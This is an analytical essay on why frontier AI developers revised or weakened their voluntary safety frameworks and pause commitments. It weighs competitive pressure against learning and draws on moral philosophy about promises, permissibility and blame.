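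This accusation is weaker than those against xAI and OpenAI. The sentence Gallagher quotes commits Google to doing evaluations, not to publishing them, so Google kept its promise if its second answer is true. The gap between the two scores is also hard to interpret, because a mode that spends longer on each problem can score higher without a new underlying model. Gallagher works for the group that made the accusation, but if Gallagher's inference is right, Google's first answer was misleading. Outsiders can't inspect the further evaluations, so for now the case mainly shows that a company can comply with a rule about testing without anyone else being able to confirm it.

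### Anthropic's two frameworks

Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than the policy, since it sets out tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In this view, Anthropic kept its detailed promises in a document that the law doesn't enforce and offered the state a vague one.

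Anthropic has said that it meets the new legal requirements through public documentation that includes the compliance framework. OpenAI likewise keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its voluntary framework. One argument for separating voluntary commitments from legal ones is that a company can promise more when it doesn't risk a fine for every ambitious goal it misses. A single enforceable document might include only the commitments that the company's lawyers were sure it could meet.

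That argument is plausible, but putting the ambitious promises in a separate document also makes them easier to withdraw. Anthropic removed its pause commitment two months after the law took effect. Having two documents is good evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit its legal exposure, but weak evidence about whether it intended to keep the voluntary promises.

Gallagher's criticism could be right even if nobody broke a rule. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow. If so, the problem is means-ends decoupling, and checking compliance more often or more closely would not fix it. However, the framework is stricter than the law in one respect. Zhu notes that it commits Anthropic to publishing a changelog along with the justification that California requires.

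Whether a policy is enforceable also doesn't determine whether it affects what the developer does. Anthropic built its classifiers when the ASL-3 safeguards were voluntary, whereas xAI's limit was in the framework it wrote to comply with the law.

Cases like these are a biased sample of broken promises, because outsiders can only catch a company breaking a rule if the rule is clear enough to check. Stelling and colleagues found that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether the developer kept them. xAI looks worst here partly because it published a numerical limit on dishonesty. A rival that promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low" could have released the same model without giving critics a clear violation to cite.

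### What OpenAI's framework requires

Another approach is to ask what a policy would allow a company to do, without waiting for the company to act. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) did this for version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, using affordance theory, which studies the actions an object makes easier or harder. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving and a locked gate prevents entry.

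Coggins and colleagues classified passages by whether each one demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action by the chief executive, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. They define a demand as something nobody can work around. They also compared the risks OpenAI prioritises with 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks identified by researchers.

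| What the framework does about evaluating or studying a risk | Number of the 24 categories |
|---|---|
| Requests some evaluation | 3 |
| Requests some research | 3 |
| Only allows evaluation | 18 |
| Demands evaluation | 0 |

The low coverage is only limited evidence against the framework, because the categories include environmental harm and unequal performance across groups, which a policy on catastrophic risk has little reason to cover. OpenAI also tests for some of the other categories outside the framework.

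Coggins and colleagues find no demands largely because of how they define the term. They reason that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", so the chief executive can always ignore it. But that is true of every voluntary policy, including the one under which Anthropic built its classifiers. Their analysis shows what the text could compel by itself, not what the company does. OpenAI has also had a legal reason to obey its own rules since January 2026, after Coggins and colleagues wrote their paper.

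Coggins and colleagues' findings about who makes safety decisions at OpenAI are more useful. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designee appoints its members, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. OpenAI wrote that the group can't "filibuster". The board can review and reverse these decisions. (Coggins and colleagues also say that Sam Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, but they cite the 2024 announcement of its creation, and he left it that September.) Westphal and Zajac's finding about powerful chief executives makes the power to overrule safety staff a concern, although the companies they studied were promising buybacks and pay plans, not safety.

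Under these clauses, OpenAI could launch a model against the advisory group's recommendation without breaking its framework. An enforcement agency could then find full compliance, and a researcher looking for decoupling would find none, because the written policy permits the launch.

Coggins and colleagues also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities, because it removed the low and medium levels from version 2. OpenAI said it removed them because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. If that is true, OpenAI would have released the same models with or without those levels, so "encourages" seems too strong.

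### Does silence about weakened rules show decoupling?

Zhu uses decoupling to explain why developers more often fail to announce weakened commitments than strengthened ones. An alternative explanation is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Structural secrecy arises in large organisations because specialists each know their own part of the work, so nobody sees how small departures from the rules add up.

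Structural secrecy would explain why changelogs are incomplete, because the people who write them record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. Zhu argues that it gives no reason to expect them to overlook weakened rules more often than strengthened ones. Decoupling would explain such a bias, because an organisation that wants to look good will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens.

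But Zhu's innocent reading, that the writers are enthusiastic about their new measures, can be combined with structural secrecy. The team that built a new safeguard usually wants people to know about it, but often no one is responsible for a deleted sentence. Specialists who report only their own work would produce the same lopsided record without anyone trying to hide anything.

In Zhu's data, 62% of new commitments were silent under the strict definition, compared with 52% of existing commitments that developers strengthened. If enthusiasm were the whole explanation, developers should announce new commitments most reliably, so this counts somewhat against the innocent reading. It isn't decisive, because 57 of the 151 new commitments came from a single Meta revision, and a company adding that many at once may summarise them in groups.

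Meyer and Rowan's theory is also difficult to apply here because it describes a gap between an organisation's rules and its work. Zhu measured a gap between a framework and the announcement that came with it, both written for the public. A company can announce every change to a rule it ignores, or quietly loosen a rule it has always followed. Silence about weakened rules is therefore some evidence that a developer cares about appearances, but it can't show whether the rules affected its work.

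Drafts of the changelogs would help distinguish the explanations. If the staff who drafted a changelog listed the weakened rules and someone later removed them from the list, image management would be the better explanation. If no draft ever mentioned the weakened rules, structural secrecy would be more likely. Outsiders can't see drafts, but they can point out an omission and watch how the developer responds. A company that merely overlooked a change has little reason to keep it out of the changelog once someone points it out.

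## What trackers and researchers conclude about the main drivers

Outsiders most often attribute these revisions to competition. However, some groups criticise a revision without explaining why it happened. Some of the best-known assessments describe only what a policy now contains or how a company behaves.

The largest source is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. The table compares it with six others. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made their prediction in July 2024, before the revisions discussed here. Chris Painter of METR commented when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy.

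| Assessor | Conclusion | Evidence | Motive or content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher, for the Midas Project | Commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model | Three alleged breaches, one revision, and remarks by Karnofsky and Kaplan | Motive |
| Future of Life Institute | Four leading developers weakened or voided pledges to pause; rhetoric outpaces conduct | Policy texts, public records, a company survey and expert grades | Content and conduct |
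| GovAI | The collective action problem is real, and candour is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep | Anthropic's old and new policies, and Karnofsky's essay | Mostly content |
| Chris Painter | Anthropic believes it must move to "triage mode" | Anthropic's new policy | Motive, in part |
| Mowshowitz | Anthropic broke promises; blaming competition leaves a lot out but isn't wrong | The policies, Karnofsky's essay, Kaplan's interview and posts by staff | Both |
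| AI Lab Watch | OpenAI's 2025 framework is clearer but "totally inadequate" | OpenAI's old and new texts | Content |
| Hermle and Leicht | Companies will discard policies that become inconvenient | The economics of AI development | Motive, as a prediction |

### The Midas Project's pattern

Gallagher sorts the failures into three kinds: OpenAI and Google evaded their rules, xAI ignored its own, and Anthropic changed its rules. Only Anthropic's case is a revision. The other three are alleged breaches of rules that stayed in place, so they show how companies may behave when a launch is near, not why they rewrite their policies. The same pressure plausibly produces both breaches and revisions, but the evidence about revisions comes from one company.

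Gallagher infers the motive from Karnofsky's admission of "an enormous amount of pressure", Kaplan's remark about competitors, and Hermle and Leicht's prediction. She thinks a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance will produce this result whoever runs the companies, and she doesn't accuse anyone of negligence.

Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed "not because its requirements were wrong, but because they applied to Anthropic alone". Karnofsky disagrees about the requirements. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the goals for the next capability levels were "not close to achievable" and that the old rules were distorting the company's safety work. Gallagher therefore accepts his evidence of pressure but not his explanation of the revision. This could be justified, since his admission of pressure was awkward for Anthropic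 and his explanation was flattering, but she doesn't make that argument. Her article also doesn't mention that Karnofsky put design flaws first.

Gallagher, of the Midas Project, wants an independent body to write safety standards, much as an independent board writes American accounting standards. Her argument is stronger if companies reliably abandon their own rules.

### How the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies

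The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in the areas they knew best. They graded against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

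These are the four leading developers, excluding xAI, that the institute accuses of weakening or voiding their pledges to pause. The report's fuller discussion attributes the criticism of OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer, so this is less of a collective finding than the summary suggests.

The four cases also differ. Anthropic removed its promise, and DeepMind dropped the sentence about pausing work. The reviewer cites OpenAI's competitor clause, but that clause concerns how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be. OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of models with Critical capabilities.

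The institute doesn't explain why the companies made these changes, but it notes that some companies cite what competitors do. Its panel worries that if no company has to apply strict rules until its rivals do, all of them may end up with weak ones. That is a reason to expect further loosening, whatever caused the changes so far.

The institute charges that the actions of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI fall short of their rhetoric. It contrasts their leaders' reassuring public statements with the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. A company could have such a gap whether it revised its framework because of what it had learned or because of pressure.

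The institute campaigns on the subject it grades. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but some have public positions of their own. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel in February disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. Another, Robert Trager, also works for GovAI.

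Some of the panel's evidence was slightly out of date. Its grading sheets used xAI's August 2025 policy, although xAI had published another in December, and version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although version 3.3 had come out eight days before the cut-off. Neither discrepancy affects the finding about pauses.

### Three readings of Anthropic's revision

In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative". They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act.

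After studying the policy closely, they became more positive about its value because the new Risk Reports and Roadmap would reveal more about Anthropic's risks and plans, and because the authors had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They did not change their view of why Anthropic wrote the policy.

They largely accept Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead, but point out that a company that believes this should push hard for regulation of the whole industry. They think Anthropic has done less of this than its argument implies it should, although they allow for the difficult political climate. This is a useful test of motive, because a company that cared mainly about revenue would be glad of the excuse to continue and less interested in regulation. The result slightly favours pressure as the explanation. However, Anthropic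 later told investors that regulation it supports could slow its growth.

Painter, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gave a different explanation, saying Anthropic believes it needs to "shift into triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk are not keeping up with AI capabilities. If that description is right, Anthropic changed its policy because it could no longer meet its earlier standards, rather than because it decided they were mistaken.

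As with other claims that a rule is infeasible, whether this counts as learning or pressure depends on whether Anthropic could have waited for the safety methods to catch up. Mowshowitz sarcastically asks whether anyone would expect a company not to release models it can't evaluate. Painter doesn't say whether waiting was possible.

Painter liked the emphasis on public risk reports and checkable goals, but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. METR had an interest in the outcome, because it had developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky and now reviews Anthropic's risk assessments. It had also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that wide adoption of good policies of this kind would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, though it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.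 Painter still called the revision more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, even though that judgment does little to promote METR's approach.

Mowshowitz comes closest to weighing both explanations. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Anthropic loosened its commitments because of competition. He thought this "oversimplifies the situation" but "doesn't seem wrong". He also believed that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, but credited the company for admitting the change before having to act on it.

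He thought Anthropic was already relying mostly on whether its own arguments seemed reasonable, with little regard for fixed limits, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks before version 3.0. If so, the revision partly recorded a change that had already happened, which makes its cause harder to date. An outsider looking for that cause should study the earlier decisions about models as well as the weeks before the new text appeared.

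Mowshowitz was personally disappointed because he had once thought Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He thinks the company knew that many people believed this and never corrected them. He expected Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse for going ahead in almost every case, but promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause on releases that Amodei announced on 30 November could be such a case if it lasts.

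### Testing the prediction from 2024

Hermle and Leicht wrote that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarises their reasoning, frontier AI is so expensive to develop that companies depend on investors and suppliers of computing power. These backers won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company founded for safety reasons must act like one that maximises profit. Hermle and Leicht wanted people to pay less attention to company policies and more to legislation.

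This prediction was made before version 3.0, so it was not fitted to that revision. Anthropic did remove its pause commitment when its leaders thought they might soon have to honour it. But the change does not seem to have been made "easily". Karnofsky spent about a year on the revision, wished it had gone much faster, and then faced a good deal of public anger. Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 safeguards, although these were inconvenient for many teams. Karnofsky says staff had to connect the classifiers to products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should be exempt.

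The prediction is also a poor way to tell learning from pressure, since faulty rules tend to be inconvenient too. Hermle and Leicht's specific mechanism would be more informative, but it has less support. None of the insiders quoted in these assessments describes an investor or supplier demanding the change. Investors may still have mattered, since leaders can anticipate what investors want without being told.

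### What the critics credit to learning

AI Lab Watch gives some of the best evidence for learning as a driver, partly because Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the project, trusts OpenAI so little. He writes that the company "historically abandons its promises whenever convenient", but he still thinks version 2 of its Preparedness Framework corrected a serious mistake.

In the Beta version, OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by retesting a model for dangerous abilities with them in place. AI Lab Watch explains that this doesn't work because safeguards usually stop someone who simply asks a dangerous question, so the model will seem safe in the test. The safeguards may still fail against a user who looks for a way around them. In version 2, OpenAI proposed to judge safeguards partly by how well they resist such attempts.

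OpenAI also paid much more attention to the danger that a misaligned model might cause harm during internal use. The Beta had a single sentence on misalignment. AI Lab Watch also agreed with removing persuasion and with dropping the "unknown unknowns" category, which it thought had never made sense.

The same assessment also criticises OpenAI for saying that its safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without explaining how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI also says less than before about forecasting when models will reach a threshold. AI Lab Watch shows that OpenAI's thinking improved in some respects, but it doesn't show what led to the improvement or whether that improvement explains why OpenAI dropped some of its promises.

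Other developers also strengthened parts of their policies. The Future of Life Institute credits DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework. It credits Meta with more detailed descriptions of how harm could occur and new provisions on loss of control. For some cyber risks, Meta now also uses benchmark scores to decide whether a model is high-risk. A company trying only to keep up with its rivals would have little reason to take on these extra duties.

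Regulation is another possible explanation, besides competition and learning. The institute notes that companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so they may have made some of the additions to comply with the law. The additions may also require less of companies than they appear to. Meta disclosed no comparable test scores for chemical and biological risks, and the panel judged its coverage of them inadequate.

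For Anthropic, the Risk Reports are better evidence. GovAI said that no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with its models, including those used only internally. Competition is a poor explanation for these reports because they give critics and rivals more information about Anthropic than it had to disclose.

GovAI, Painter and Mowshowitz all assessed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy before the company published the four later versions listed in its changelog. Version 3.2 partly addressed GovAI's complaint that the policy required outside review only under narrow conditions. Anthropic may have been responding to such criticism, although it never made the review compulsory in the way GovAI might have wanted.

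Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who regretted how firmly staff had presented the old promises, argues more broadly that companies learned from experience. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that precise capability thresholds proved extremely hard to define years in advance. He considers it "kind of a success story" that companies discovered this through voluntary policies, because governments might otherwise have written the same mistake into law. This is a sensible reason to experiment with voluntary rules, but it applies better to the thresholds than to the promise to pause, since a company can improve how it measures danger and still promise to stop if the danger is too great.

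### How much rests on Karnofsky and Kaplan

Several assessors agree that competition matters, but they did not reach this view independently. Gallagher, GovAI and Mowshowitz all rely on Karnofsky's essay. Gallagher, Mowshowitz and Semafor also quote Kaplan's interview with TIME. If either man misjudged his colleagues' reasons, or chose his words to win an argument, the accounts that rely on him would repeat the error.

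The other assessments overlap too. The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks using indicators and evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues compared the same policies. The institute also took some of its evidence about safety research from AI Lab Watch. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) summarized the institute's report for more people but added no evidence.

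Nearly all the assessors belong to a fairly small community that worries about catastrophic risk from AI. They read one another's work, and most already doubted voluntary commitments before 2026. None is an investor, customer or business historian, who might know more about how companies ordinarily weigh promises against sales.

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat competition as a reason not to pause alone. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. The Future of Life Institute adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and that DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. All three would need other leading companies to stop too, and none offered to go first. But these statements are about pausing in general and don't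 explain particular edits to OpenAI's or DeepMind's framework.

Gallagher and GovAI also mean different things by competition. Gallagher emphasises that a company that pauses loses ground in the market, whereas GovAI accepts Anthropic's argument that a careful company that falls behind loses its ability to make AI safer. Only the first claim is about protecting sales, so counting both sources as support for "competition" hides their disagreement about motive.

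### The price of explaining oneself

Karnofsky's essay lets researchers quote an insider on the pressure at Anthropic. DeepMind and Meta have published nothing comparable about their own promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute says DeepMind "effectively voided" its promises, a charge at least as serious as the one against Anthropic, but the person who led that revision has given no explanation that researchers can quote. Anthropic will therefore tend to look more pressured than developers that don't explain their changes, even if all of them faced the same pressure.

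One reader of Mowshowitz's essay objected that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". The quoted phrase is unfair to OpenAI, which has a safety framework and has kept parts of it that Anthropic's framework no longer matches. But the reader was right that a company gives its critics more to criticize when it makes firm promises and then explains why it dropped them.

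A proper use of the evidence would raise suspicion of the silent companies too. Suppose Larkfield and its rival Northmoor both loosen a similar rule. Competition in their industry is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, it causes 90% of such revisions, and if it is weak, 30%. Before either company explains itself, the chance that competition caused its revision is:

(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 60%

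Larkfield then truthfully admits that competition was the cause. Northmoor stays silent, as it always does. Larkfield's admission is three times as likely if competition is strong, so the chance of strong competition rises from 50% to 75%. The chance that competition caused Northmoor's revision becomes:

(0.75 × 90%) + (0.25 × 30%) = 75%

These figures are invented, but the direction of the change in suspicion doesn't depend on them. The outsider should suspect Northmoor more than before, even though it has admitted nothing. Someone who concluded that Larkfield was unusually weak-willed would be treating Northmoor's silence as evidence of innocence.

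The reasoning applies only to pressure that the companies share. Part of the pressure Karnofsky described came from Anthropic's own policy, because staff knew that finding a dangerous capability could force a pause. A company without such a policy would not have felt that pressure, though it might have felt the same urge to release its models quickly.

Candour also produces evidence in a company's favour. Karnofsky's essay is the main source on the design flaws in Anthropic's old policy as well as on the pressure, so outsiders know less about both at companies that stayed silent. Anthropic also came first in five of the six areas graded by the Future of Life Institute, partly because of its transparency. Graders can mark a company down for withholding a test result, but they can't tell what motive it is withholding.

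To compare companies fairly, an outsider should start with evidence available for all of them, mainly texts and dates. By Zhu's counts, Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's version 2 loosened old commitments about equally often. Insider accounts can then help explain Anthropic's changes, but they can't show that its motives were worse than OpenAI's.

### Where the assessors disagree

The assessors who closely studied version 3.0 agree on most of the facts. Anthropic ended its implied promise to pause, kept the protections it already had, and announced the main change openly. GovAI and Mowshowitz think openly ending the promise was better than keeping one Anthropic wouldn't honour.

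GovAI and Mowshowitz cite the same footnote but disagree about how firm Anthropic's old promise was. GovAI reads the footnote as making every commitment conditional in principle. If so, Anthropic mostly clarified an existing condition, which fits the explanation that it was correcting a design flaw. Mowshowitz reads the footnote as an emergency exception in case a careless rival reached a threshold first, whereas Anthropic may now reach one first itself. On that reading, Anthropic gave itself a new freedom, and competition would explain more of the change. The wording favours Mowshowitz's reading, because a condition that applies only in certain cases is narrower than a general right to proceed.

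They also disagree about whether the new measures make up for the lost promise. GovAI thinks the Risk Reports and Roadmap help to compensate. Mowshowitz doubts that the embarrassment of missing a listed goal can replace the threat of having to stop. The Future of Life Institute recommends reversing the change altogether. None of these positions depends on knowing why Anthropic revised its policy.

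## Whether the motive matters for judging a weakened commitment

GovAI, Mowshowitz and the Future of Life Institute could disagree about version 3.0 without settling why Anthropic wrote it, because they were mostly asking whether the new policy was good enough. People who object that a company weakened its policy "because of competition" often mean more than that the new policy is inadequate. They may think the company broke its word, deserves blame, or will do the same again. Motive matters much more to some of these judgements than to others.

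| Judgement | What mainly decides it | How much motive matters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new policy better or worse for safety? | What people will do under the new rules | Only indirectly |
| Did the developer break a promise? | What it promised, to whom and with what exceptions | Very little |
| How much blame does it deserve? | Its reasons, what it knew and how openly it acted | A great deal |
| What will it do next? | Whether the causes of this change will recur | A good deal |

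An observer can judge whether a developer broke a promise separately from whether it had good reasons to change its policy. Oliver Habryka thinks Anthropic broke a promise, but also that the security commitments in its old policy were never achievable. GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasons, but understood why some people now trusted the company's commitments less, since it had let them believe that the pause was binding.

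### Judging a policy on its merits

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky asks readers to consider whether a revision improves the policy, without starting from a strong presumption that changing a policy is bad or that it is fine. He writes that good policies should be hard to change for bad reasons, but that not every policy should be hard to change for every reason.

The main argument that motive doesn't matter is that a rule protects people regardless of why a company adopted it. If Larkfield screens its customers only to impress reporters, the screening still stops the same attackers. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. The man is just as safe even though the tyrant deserves no admiration.

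Karnofsky also says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. Companies that expect to be punished whenever they weaken a commitment have good reason to promise little, especially if critics judge broken promises more harshly than the absence of promises.

But a policy's merits are hard to separate from the company's character if the policy leaves a lot to the company's judgement. A promise to stop at a fixed point is fairly easy to assess, whoever makes it, while the value of a promise to weigh risks and benefits depends on how the company weighs them. Version 3.0 replaced several fixed requirements with promises of the second kind, so it is harder to judge on its merits alone than the previous version. GovAI could not even tell whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the commitments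 it still makes regardless of what its rivals do. To estimate how a company will use this freedom, outsiders need some idea of its motives.

### An act's permissibility and its meaning

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it means. An act's meaning is what a person's willingness to do it for their particular reason signifies to them and to others.

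Scanlon had developed the idea in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Judith Thomson, is a doctor who dislikes a dying patient and is glad to give a painkiller that will also end the patient's life. The doctor's malice is a serious fault, but if the drug is the right treatment, the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

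Scanlon treats promises the same way. If someone breaks a promise because doing so is more profitable, we might criticise them for putting profit first, but he thinks the act is wrong because they promised. If they had asked beforehand why they shouldn't take the more profitable course, the proper answer would have been "because you promised", not "because you would be acting for profit".

Anthropic was wrong to drop its pause commitment if the commitment was a binding promise and no valid exception applied, even if every director cared only about safety. Otherwise, dropping it was permissible, even if some directors were thinking about sales.

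Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, doubts that the two questions can always be separated. Suppose someone tells your friends a true but embarrassing story about you, just to humiliate you. The aim seems to be part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and we need no deeper explanation of why it is wrong. Similarly, Larkfield would be hiding a danger if it dropped a safety test because it expected a damning result, but not if it made the same policy edit only to save money. Scanlon could reply that the wrong lies in leaving people exposed to a danger that Larkfield had a duty to investigate. That reply works fairly well here, because the duty would exist whatever Larkfield's reasons were.

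Scanlon accepts that motive can matter indirectly when people deal with someone only because they assume a particular motive. Lillehammer describes a rich relative who is generous to a future heir, believing that the heir cares about the relative's health. If the heir cares only about the money, the heir is taking advantage of a mistake. Similarly, some researchers may have joined an AI developer because they believed it would put safety before sales. If its leaders knew this was false and let those researchers keep believing it, the leaders wronged them, even if the company never changed its policy.

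### Promises that are meant to hold under pressure

Critics of the merits-only view argue that it leaves out the purpose of a commitment. A promise from Larkfield is useful because the company might later be tempted to act differently, and if Larkfield could drop the promise whenever it became burdensome, the promise would hardly constrain it. The commenter aysja makes a related point about Anthropic by quoting its first policy, in which the company wrote that the danger from other developers' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

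According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Joseph Raz held that a promise gives you a reason to do what you promised and a reason to disregard most of the considerations against it. On his account, a company that made a safety commitment would normally have agreed to disregard lost sales.

Thomas Hobbes thought that when no common power can enforce an agreement, a reasonable suspicion that the other side won't keep it makes it void. But he required the suspicion to come from something that happened after the agreement, because nobody is excused from a promise by an obstacle that didn't stop them from making it.

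Scanlon applies a looser version of the same test. He rejects a principle that people must keep promises whatever happens, because it would constrain them too much. Whether a burden justifies breaking a promise depends on its size, whether the person could have foreseen it, and whether allowing such an exception would undermine the point of promising.

The more foreseeable a problem was, the less it justifies Anthropic's change. Competition from less careful developers was plainly foreseeable in 2023. METR discussed it when it introduced the idea of these policies, and Anthropic wrote an emergency exception for an extreme case of it. The company had less reason to expect that its tests could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. The political changes fall in between. Karnofsky recalls that the first policies appeared when prospects for strong regulation seemed near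 their peak, and says 2026 looks nothing like what people would have predicted from the progress made in 2023. Anthropic could reasonably have hoped for regulation, but relying on it was a risk.

The cause of a revision can affect whether a company had a good excuse for it, even if the motive doesn't. A company that learns something it could not have known when it made the commitment has a better excuse than one that runs into a difficulty it had described in advance.

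### The right to revise

Anthropic's defenders reply that it always kept the right to revise its RSP. Karnofsky makes this point and adds that he had expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, noting that other major projects he worked on became almost unrecognisable. Another commenter answers that changing a project's course is different from making safety commitments and then going back on them.

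Hobbes argued that someone who can release himself from an obligation isn't bound by it, which is also a problem for a general right to revise. His argument applies less strictly to Anthropic than to a person making a private resolution, because Anthropic's board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Karnofsky spent a year on the revision. But none of these people represents the public that the promise was meant to protect.

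Habryka compares the situation to LessWrong's privacy policy. Suppose he tells a worried user that the site has committed never to share private messages with third parties. A week later, he uses a clause that lets him change the policy and shares them all. The user would feel cheated, and pointing out that the clause had always been there would not help much.

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the website's user has no chance to protect their messages, whereas Anthropic announced its change before it said that it had met any threshold that would have required a pause. A fairer comparison would be a website that announces the change and lets users delete their messages before it takes effect. But early notice can't help people who had already chosen a job or a political strategy because of the old policy.

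Not every expectation is a promise, and the difference affects what a developer owes people. According to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), Scanlon's principles allow someone who has created a lesser expectation to meet it, warn people in time, or compensate them for their losses, but someone who has promised must perform. Anthropic's announcement therefore did much of what the company owed people if the RSP was only a strong statement of policy, but a warning was not enough if the RSP was a promise.

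### Who relied on the old policy

Karnofsky asked critics to say who had been promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. As an example, Habryka said he had often met people who argued that it was vital to beat China to powerful AI. When he replied that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how unrealistic the security goal was. Another commenter had discussed this kind of security with funders and policy researchers and had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy, but thought it could still have contributed.

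Habryka's larger claim is that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety, by his estimate, moved to plans built on conditional commitments, such as work on tests that would show when a developer had to stop. He would have preferred people to campaign for direct regulation. Karnofsky answered that testing had always attracted more resources than conditional commitments and had other uses, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Habryka then agreed that he had overstated some of the proportions, and estimated that the RSP drove about 15% to 20% of Anthropic's safety work.

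Even the lower figure suggests the policy affected what many people did. But someone who worked on dangerous-capability tests because governments might require them was relying on the possibility of regulation, not on Anthropic's commitment. The people with the clearest complaint are those who took a job at Anthropic, or defended it in public, because staff had told them it would pause.

Karnofsky's question about reliance is also less decisive than it seems. In Scanlon's account, a promise binds even if the other person would have done nothing differently without it. If you promise to keep someone's embarrassing secret, you can't tell it just because they never acted on your promise. Evidence of reliance shows how much harm a broken promise did, and it matters more if Anthropic created only an expectation rather than making a promise.

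### Rules that require the wrong act

A rigid commitment can also make a company do something harmful. Karnofsky calls such commitments double-edged because they make it harder to do the wrong thing later if the company predicts the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it predicts badly. He thinks a pause by Anthropic in today's political climate could be an example, because it would make the company look deluded and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money.

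This is a good reason to allow exceptions, but it doesn't show that the company alone should decide when one applies. A company under pressure will find it easy to believe that keeping its promise would now be wrong. Larkfield could have promised to keep its rule unless an outside panel agreed that following it would increase the danger. That would have let the company act on new evidence while making it harder to present a lost sale as a safety reason for breaking the rule.

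### Blame

Motive matters most when deciding whether to blame the developer. As Lillehammer explains, Scanlon thinks that blaming someone means concluding that their reasons show something about them that damages their relations with others, and changing your attitude toward them accordingly. Blame in this sense doesn't require punishment or anger. A friend who discovers that you have been deceitful may keep dealing with you for convenience but stop confiding in you. Similarly, a regulator who used to accept a developer's word might start asking for documents.

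Suppose one company drops a promise because its directors believe that stopping development while others continue would make the world more dangerous, while another does so because its directors want their shares to rise. Both deserve criticism if they broke a promise, but the second deserves more.

The evidence is weakest on motive. Outsiders can sometimes show that competition caused a change, but they can rarely tell whether the directors feared harm to the world or lost sales. Different decision-makers in the same company may also have had different motives. It is safer to base blame on conduct that outsiders can check, such as whether the company listed its changes fully, warned people before it acted, and corrected false impressions that had helped it recruit.

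A company can also deserve blame for making a promise, even if it was right to drop it. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. If that impression was false from the start, Anthropic was at fault in 2023, and a well-reasoned revision three years later doesn't change that.

### Predicting the next revision

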